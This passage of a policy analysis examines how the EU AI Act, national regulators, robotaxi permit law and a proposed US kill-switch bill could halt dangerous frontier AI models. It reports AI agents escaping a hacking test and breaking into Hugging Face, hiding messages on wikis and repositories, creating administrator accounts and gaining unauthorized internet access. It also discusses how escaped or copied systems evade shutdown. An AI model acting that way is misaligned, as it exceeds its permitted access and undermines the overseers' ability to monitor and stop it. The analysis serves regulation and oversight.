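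A company could challenge this power by arguing that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature withheld. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act, and its Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the procedural rules itself, under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fines. The Commission would have a good reply in the 1980 *Camera Care* case, where the EU's highest court held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force didn't mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission needed the power to make its final decisions effective. The same reasoning fits AI models well, but no court has yet applied it to them.

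Interim measures also require an apparent violation. If a provider had complied with the Act and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead. Such cases are probably rare, since a serious uncontrolled danger usually suggests that the provider assessed or reduced the risks badly.

### If the provider refuses

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the same maximum applies to withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. The violation must be intentional or negligent. The maximum would be €900 million for a company with sales of €30 billion and €15 million for one with sales of €100 million,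 since 3% of the latter is only €3 million.

Before fining a company that defied a recall, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, a deadline the Commission can extend. The company could therefore keep selling the model for at least three weeks, and in practice much longer, before paying anything. The procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments", but Article 101 seems to provide only for fines, so the Commission may lack the daily penalty that Norway used against Meta. The rules also do not specify a penalty for disobeying an interim measure, so the Commission would have to treat the disobedience as a violation of the Act itself or of a request under Article 93.

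Most large developers would probably comply anyway, because they have European customers, staff and contracts to protect. A company with little business in Europe might behave more like Clearview AI, which has ignored several European fines.

### The national route for other AI systems

The Act treats an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, separately from the model it may run on. National market surveillance authorities, which have traditionally done work such as removing dangerous toys and appliances from shops, supervise most systems. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company made both the system and its general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT.

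The European Commission's *Article 79* summarizes how a national authority can stop an AI system. If the authority has good reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the AI Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system does not comply, the authority gives the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, and must notify the Commission and the other member states.

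The other states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified and the other states must take similar action. If one does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure was justified. For a practice that the Act prohibits, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. The provisional ban stays in force in the first country during this time, so an objection delays only its spread to the rest of the EU.

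The neighbouring articles cover special cases. Article 80 lets an authority challenge a company's claim that its system is not "high-risk", a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits. Article 82 applies to high-risk systems that follow the rules but still endanger people. Article 83 requires an authority to restrict or remove a high-risk system if the company does not correct formal faults, such as missing technical documents.

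Many of these powers currently have no rules to enforce, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules just before they were due to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this law, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates below come mainly from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
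| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, with some exceptions |
| New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
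| Duties for high-risk systems | 2027 and 2028, depending on the system |

According to a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) reproduced by Springlex, the national procedure should apply to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. Since the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also postponed, only the prohibitions and transparency duties can support a halt for now. If a European benefits agency adopted a formula as faulty as Idaho's now, the people affected would still need privacy or human rights law to stop it.

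The new bans on intimate and abuse images are more immediately useful. They came into force 11 months after Grok was used to undress people in large numbers of photographs, and Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. European authorities now have a law aimed specifically at generating such images, which Indonesia and Malaysia did not have in January.

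### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

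Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some questions concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

Meanwhile, more incidents came to light. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but did not say when. The date matters because the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

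On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. He said it was high time for the developers "to get their house in order" and reminded them that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. Regnier did not threaten to recall any specific model, and his statement had no legal effect.

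The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported them. They concern the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

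Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models from developers of the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape from, which suggests that the Commission believes the Act gives it some say over how companies contain their tests.

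On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has also asked whether the attacks affected any organizations based in the EU. It had announced no recall, restriction or interim measure 124 days after the powers began.

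### Does the Act cover a model that stays inside the company?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act has an exemption for research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If the Act does not cover such a model, the Commission may have no authority over the experiment that prompted its questions.

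The companies have three strong textual arguments. First, the definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Second, Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Third, the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of business, and a company that experiments on its own servers in the United States supplies nothing to anyone in Europe.

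The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. A provider also has to tell the Commission once it becomes clear that a model still in development will count as one with systemic risk, so at least some duties begin before release. Under recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses may be covered. For example, if a model writes much of the code for a company's next commercial product, it is hard to argue that its use is not essential to that product.

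The Commission's 2025 guidelines strengthen this case. They count everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. On that view, an experimental version of a model already on sale in Europe is not a new, exempt model. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could disagree.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into another company's servers does not fit that definition, even though it may be more dangerous than a planned trial. The exemption could therefore still apply.

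The companies have the better argument about a newly trained model that they never release, but the Commission has the better argument about versions of a model already on the European market. Andrš warns that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't cover a model they keep in-house, which is fair advice while the question is undecided. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a middle course, which would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

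Even if the Commission wins this argument, a recall would be the wrong remedy, because a model that was never on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. The power to request risk reduction would be more useful, for example by requiring a developer to test its agents on computers with no route to the internet. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first, which could be difficult if the developer had already changed or deleted it.

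### What a recall would stop, and how soon

A recall of an ordinary product returns the goods to the manufacturer. ChatGPT and Claude run largely in American data centres, so there is usually nothing to return. The Act defines recall for AI systems, though not separately for models, and the definition includes disabling their use. To recall a hosted model, the developer would stop serving customers in the EU and disable any copies on European cloud servers.

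The Commission's powers extend to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But these powers protect the EU market, so a developer could comply by geoblocking the 27 member countries. That is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June. A geoblock would have the same weaknesses as Italy's block on a larger scale, since a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European hospital. A recall also could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1.

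A restriction could be more precise than Lutnick's order to Anthropic. The Commission might let hospitals and security teams keep using a model while closing it to new customers, or ask the provider to disable only the model's ability to run as an unsupervised agent. A restriction might also have some effect outside Europe. If the Commission allowed a model back only after a repair, the developer would probably install the same repair everywhere, as Anthropic did with its new classifier after the American order.

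The ordinary route is too slow for an emergency. If the Commission allowed a week for information and another for access to the model, tested it for two weeks, gave the company the usual ten working days to respond, and allowed three days to comply, the process would take about 45 days without extensions or disputes. The AI Office would struggle to keep to that schedule in several cases at once, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe report from before the office's powers began. The office does have outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

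The Commission could legally order interim measures within a day or two of learning about a danger, but in 2019 it took 112 days to do so after opening a competition case against the chipmaker Broadcom. That was its first such order in 18 years. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a feature that paid people to watch videos, and TikTok withdrew the feature in the EU two days later, before any order. The TikTok case is probably the better guide to how a large AI company would react, because competition cases involve complicated economics and rarely endanger lives.

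In both cases, the Commission could observe the conduct from outside. With a frontier model, the Commission may depend on the developer to report that something has gone wrong. Even an immediate recall would not stop agents running inside an American laboratory, such as those in July.

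## What stopping a frontier system would require

The attack on Hugging Face was over before any authority knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. For a legal halt to have prevented it, six things would have had to happen in order:

1. Someone detects the danger.
2. An authority has the power to act and enough evidence to use it.
3. The order reaches whoever controls the system.
4. Whoever controls it can switch it off.
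5. Someone verifies that it is off.
6. The authority sets conditions for switching it back on.

Italy's order against ChatGPT met nearly all of these requirements, and anyone in Italy could check the block by trying to log in. Each requirement is harder to meet with a frontier system.

### From the first alert to the restart

The best late chance to prevent the agents' break-in at Hugging Face came on 27 June, two weeks before it happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using a shared software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen similar behaviour in late May, including forbidden internet access.

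A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an agent doing its job can look much like one that is escaping. An internal test that goes wrong is also visible only to the developer's staff and the eventual victim, whereas passers-by can see a robotaxi hit someone. In July the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

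Few authorities have a power suited to a test that escapes from a laboratory. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued in May that the US administration lacked the authority to make developers submit frontier models for vetting. Five weeks later, Lutnick used export law to stop a frontier model already on sale, and the European Commission can now request a recall. Neither power fits this case well. Evidence is also a problem, because an authority has to judge what a model might do next, often from tests it can't run without the developer's help.

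An order to OpenAI in July would have reached the right company, once someone had identified it, but not everything the agents were using. They had stored credentials and attack code in an account on one outside service, and relayed traffic through a customer's application on another. The Decoder reports that the attack compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face.

Switching the model off was comparatively easy because it ran on machines OpenAI controlled. On 20 July staff stopped the hacking tests, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. An order that only stopped the model would have left those accounts in place. A system with that much control over its developer's network might also be able to interfere with its own shutdown.

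Verifying that a model has been fully shut down can be hard even for its owner. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was off. OpenAI then found another version of it that had little traffic, and shut that version down on 29 July. If a developer can overlook a copy of its own model for six days, an outside inspector would need very good access to do better.

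OpenAI had also restarted its tests too early. On 5 July, the company took the software store offline after the agents' activity crashed it. It closed the gaps it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the public internet through a flaw OpenAI had not known about. Since the attack, OpenAI has decided case by case whether such models may run again, with monitoring, review and limits on network access. An authority would have to decide whether to accept the company's conditions or write its own, and it would probably know less about the system than OpenAI, which misjudged it in July.

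### How the law's pace compares with the attack's

According to The Decoder, the agents carried out about 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. The official responses took much longer.

| | Starts with | Ends with | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | The agents' first action | Their last action | 2.5 |
| Italy and ChatGPT | Data leak | Binding order | 10 |
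| Florida and OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Request for an interim order | 69 |
| California and OpenAI | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Lawsuit | 118 |

If a regulator had learned of the intrusion in its first minute and acted as quickly as the Garante did, its order would have come a week after the agents' last action. Florida took about 27 times as long to file its motion as the agents took to carry out the whole attack.

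The comparison is unfair to the states. Two and a half days is the length of an attack, whereas the other figures measure how long officials took to respond, and only Italy's response was an order. Florida and California were responding to an attack that had ended, by a model that OpenAI was shutting down, so they had less reason to hurry than a regulator facing an attack in progress. Florida's case also spent much of the 69 days in the wrong court. Mealey's, in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), reported its return on 10 September, 18 days before the motion. The length of the attack also depends on what counts as part of it. Fortune (2026) dates it from 9 to 13 July, while OpenAI dates the break-in itself from 11 to 13 July.

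The alert of 27 June is a more useful starting point. An authority that acted within ten days, as the Garante did, would have issued its order by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests and the day before agents reached the internet by the route that led to Hugging Face. That order could have narrowly prevented the attack, if the authority had known what OpenAI's staff knew and had taken it more seriously than they did. California's 2025 statute gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Even if the alert had counted as one, which is doubtful, the report would not have been due until 12 July, in the middle of the break-in, so faster orders would have helped little without faster reporting.

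### Robotaxis: a stop that comes with the permit

California can stop a robotaxi company quickly because nobody may run driverless cars there without a permit. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver.

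The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It does not need a judge's approval. When it suspended Cruise, the DMV cited rules covering unsafe vehicles, misrepresented safety information and conduct that makes testing unreasonably risky, along with one that requires immediate suspension when public safety demands it. Cruise had five days to appeal.

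The allegation of misrepresentation concerned a video that Cruise showed officials the day after the collision. According to the DMV, the recording they saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October, halfway through the 22 days. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later concluded that employees had tried to show it all, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

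Cruise heard about the suspension at 10:30 that morning and said it would pause its driverless cars in San Francisco, according to TechYes' *California dmv suspends cruise robotaxi permit safety* (2023). Within days Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the United States, although the order applied only in California. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but gave Cruise a list of steps for getting the permits back. It left a separate permit for testing with a safety driver in force. Cruise never brought its driverless service back to California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition, so the suspension was not the only cause of the company's end.

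In November 2026 the DMV used a narrower version of the same power against Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from California's freeways (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Rides on city streets continued. *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. On 17 November the company said it had stopped using freeways nationwide (CNA, 2026, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*). Outside California this was voluntary, like Cruise's national pause.

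Much of this could work for frontier models. A licence puts the burden on the company to show that it is safe to continue. Making misrepresentation a ground for suspension lets an authority act on a misleading report without first proving a technical fault. An authority could also order a partial stop, such as letting a model answer questions but barring it from running as an unsupervised agent, much as Waymo kept its city rides. Most importantly, Cruise needed a permit for testing as well as for carrying passengers, while OpenAI needed none for the tests that led to the July attack.

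Other features of robotaxi halts would not carry over to a frontier system. A robotaxi company has a known number of cars in known cities. Once a car is stopped, it stays off the road, and nobody can download a copy of it. Robotaxi accidents also happen one at a time, whereas the harm from a frontier model may come all at once.

A permit doesn't guarantee caution either. In August 2023, a second state agency let Cruise expand in San Francisco although the city had asked the agency to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

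### Copies, foreign servers and dependent users

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no company can switch off their copies. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what a government could do about an AI system that is spreading by itself. They say that shutting it down is technically fairly simple if it runs only in data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could stop it once it has spread to personal computers. The last resorts they suggest researching include cutting power to parts of the grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, which could themselves cause disasters.

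The practical time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its release. After that, an authority can still order cloud companies not to host it. This would affect large users most, because the biggest models need far more computing power than a home computer has, but a criminal group or a foreign government could rent or buy enough. Anthropic, by contrast, had central control of its two strongest models in June and turned both off within hours. An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* concludes that a kill switch "assumes a central point of control that AI deployment does not have", which is right about open weights but too broad as a general claim.

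National borders create a similar gap. A government can make a developer on its territory shut down servers abroad, but it can't do the same to a foreign rival or to someone who has stolen the weights. Clearview, which operated openly, ignored European orders for years. If several countries have models of similar ability, stopping one mostly protects against dangers specific to that model, such as a tendency to escape from tests. It protects much less against misuse, because an attacker can switch to another model.

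Unlike stopping a public service, stopping a system that a company uses only internally doesn't disrupt outside customers. But an authority may never learn that the system is in use. The remedies are reporting duties, inspectors inside the company and protection for employees who report dangers, all of which have to exist before the emergency.

The disruption caused by halting a model in public use depends on what people have built on it. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters can go back to typing them, but one that has cut its night staff because a model sorts urgent scans can't replace those staff in an hour, and patients may be harmed. Companies face a milder version of this problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* warns that a government-ordered shutdown of a model could interrupt a business unless it has another model ready to take over.

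Defenders of computer systems are the hardest case for a halt order. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with AI. A broad order to stop capable models during an attack could deprive the victims of such tools while the attackers kept using copies the order did not reach.

### Restricting a model by degrees

One way to reduce these costs is to prepare something less drastic than a shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early version of this idea, borrowing from the way companies respond to security incidents. A developer prepares in advance, monitors the model after release, carries out a correction when something goes wrong, and then recovers and follows up. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarizes the possible corrections:

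- restrict particular users;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- disable a capability or feature;
- prohibit certain uses;
- shut the model down.

A developer can combine these, and should decide beforehand what would trigger each one. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 was a correction of this kind. If the filter had been ready on 12 June, the government would have had less reason to demand more.

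The weakness is that the developer decides whether to act. O'Brien and colleagues themselves list harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles. A company that restricts its best model loses customers to competitors who don't. Developers can also simply misjudge, as in the July incident. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, an alert and people on call, and they chose to let the test run. A trigger written in advance, such as an automatic stop whenever an agent gains unauthorized internet access, would have left less to their judgement.

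Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what a government would need to stop dangerous AI work without relying on developers. The institute favours an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The researchers rate each measure's technical readiness as high if nothing technical stands in the way, medium if it needs significant work, and low if it lacks even a working prototype.

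| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres | High |
| Restrict or shut off chips at the data centre | High |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |
| Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

The ratings suggest that a government could now stop a system in a known data centre, but not one that has leaked. They cover only technology. Any large state could already inspect its own data centres, but inspecting a rival's would take a treaty. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand government authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous systems exist would require more intrusive measures.

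Some of the cheaper emergency measures proposed would limit the harm even if nobody found the system that caused it. Cloud companies and online banks could check customers' identities more strictly, so that an escaped system would have trouble renting computers or moving money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have cut-offs that stop a failure from spreading.

### New emergency powers

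The most developed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to maintain the ability to cut off particular users, stop a model from running or shut it down entirely. They would have to report a covered incident within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

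The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) specifies more of what a working stop requires than any order issued so far. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify this by audit, inspection or other technical checks. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. For a company with sales of $30 billion a year, that is about a quarter of daily revenue, a substantial penalty but perhaps not enough to deter a company that expected to earn far more by continuing.

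The trigger is much too narrow. A covered incident must already have happened, and must be one of four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, which includes pursuing a goal the developer did not intend.

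Some of these can sensibly occur before anyone is hurt. But the bill would probably not have applied to either of the two major scares of 2026. In June, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and nothing on the list covers that. The July attack began in a test, and the definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others, but an internal research model did most of the damage in the July attack.

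A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the argument might fail because the bill does not define "other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* criticizes the exclusion for removing the scenarios that prompted the bill. For the July attack, that account of the bill's origin can't be quite right, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The sponsors have had time to amend the bill since.

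The revenue test could also exempt new models. A company must have earned at least $500 million from the covered technology in the previous calendar year. If "covered technology" means the particular model, a new release has no revenue from the year before, so the law doesn't apply during its first months, when its dangers are least familiar. The department could revise the definition by rule, but it would be better for Congress to fix it first.

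The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants it passed before the current Congress ends. As introduced, a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding their own rules on incident reporting, but according to a later summary from one of its sponsors, stricter state laws would remain in force. Whether state rules survive matters for detection because California's reporting rule is one of the few that exist.

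According to TechRound, an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with the support of 11 MPs, would let a British minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. Shutting down a data centre could stop an open-weight model running on its servers, whoever made the model. It would also cut off everyone else who used the data centre, so it is much less targeted than an order to a developer.

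Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models* describes Amodei's June proposal, which would let the government act earlier by blocking a model that failed outside tests. Blocking a model before release is much less disruptive than withdrawing it, because no hospital or company depends on it yet. But a check at release comes too late if the model is already dangerous during testing.

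### Abuse, error and lost benefits

A government that can stop an AI model can also use the threat of a shutdown to punish or control its developer. This is a serious concern in the United States, where a judge found in August that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consult others and report to Congress, and it lets the company go to a federal appeals court. But the company would first have 48 hours to ask the same secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout and would have no expiry date.

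A better safeguard would be for the order to lapse after a week or two unless a judge or an independent panel confirmed it, much as the Garante's board had to ratify the order against ChatGPT. A judge could review secret evidence in private. The government could still act quickly, and a company would not have to wait months to challenge a baseless order.

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) answers critics by pointing to June, when officials had to improvise with export law because they had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", he writes. This is a good argument for a statute. He also says that the bill allows a shutdown only when no lesser measure would work. That overstates the text, which requires an order to be proportionate but doesn't require the secretary to try a restriction first.

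Officials will sometimes be wrong, and how wrong they can afford to be depends on how long the stop lasts. Suppose that switching off a model costs its users $50 million a day, and that officials fear an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A two-day stop costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1% chance of the attack. A stop of 19 days, the length of Fable 5's absence, costs $950 million and needs almost a 10% chance. An authority can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence for a day or two, but it should need much better evidence to continue. (If the possible harm includes many deaths, the tolerable chance of error rises a great deal.)

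CyberScoop objects to mandatory kill switches mainly on security grounds, comparing them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The comparison is weak for models that run on their developer's servers. Anthropic could already switch Fable 5 off, and the bill would leave the switch with the company instead of giving the government its own access. An intruder could still use the switch to cut off banks or power companies that depend on the model, so a developer should require several people to approve its use.

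The bill lists transferring work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model among the measures the department should consider requiring. This is the best way to handle users' dependence on a halted system, but only if they have tested the replacement. An earlier version may also have the same fault, particularly if the fault comes from training methods used for both. Hospitals and utilities would be safer with a second supplier or a way to work without AI for a few days.

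CyberScoop also asks why a foreign government would rely on American AI that Washington can switch off. Foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut them off with a letter. A statute would not remove that worry, but one with published grounds, a duty to warn users and court review would give them a better idea of when they might be cut off again.
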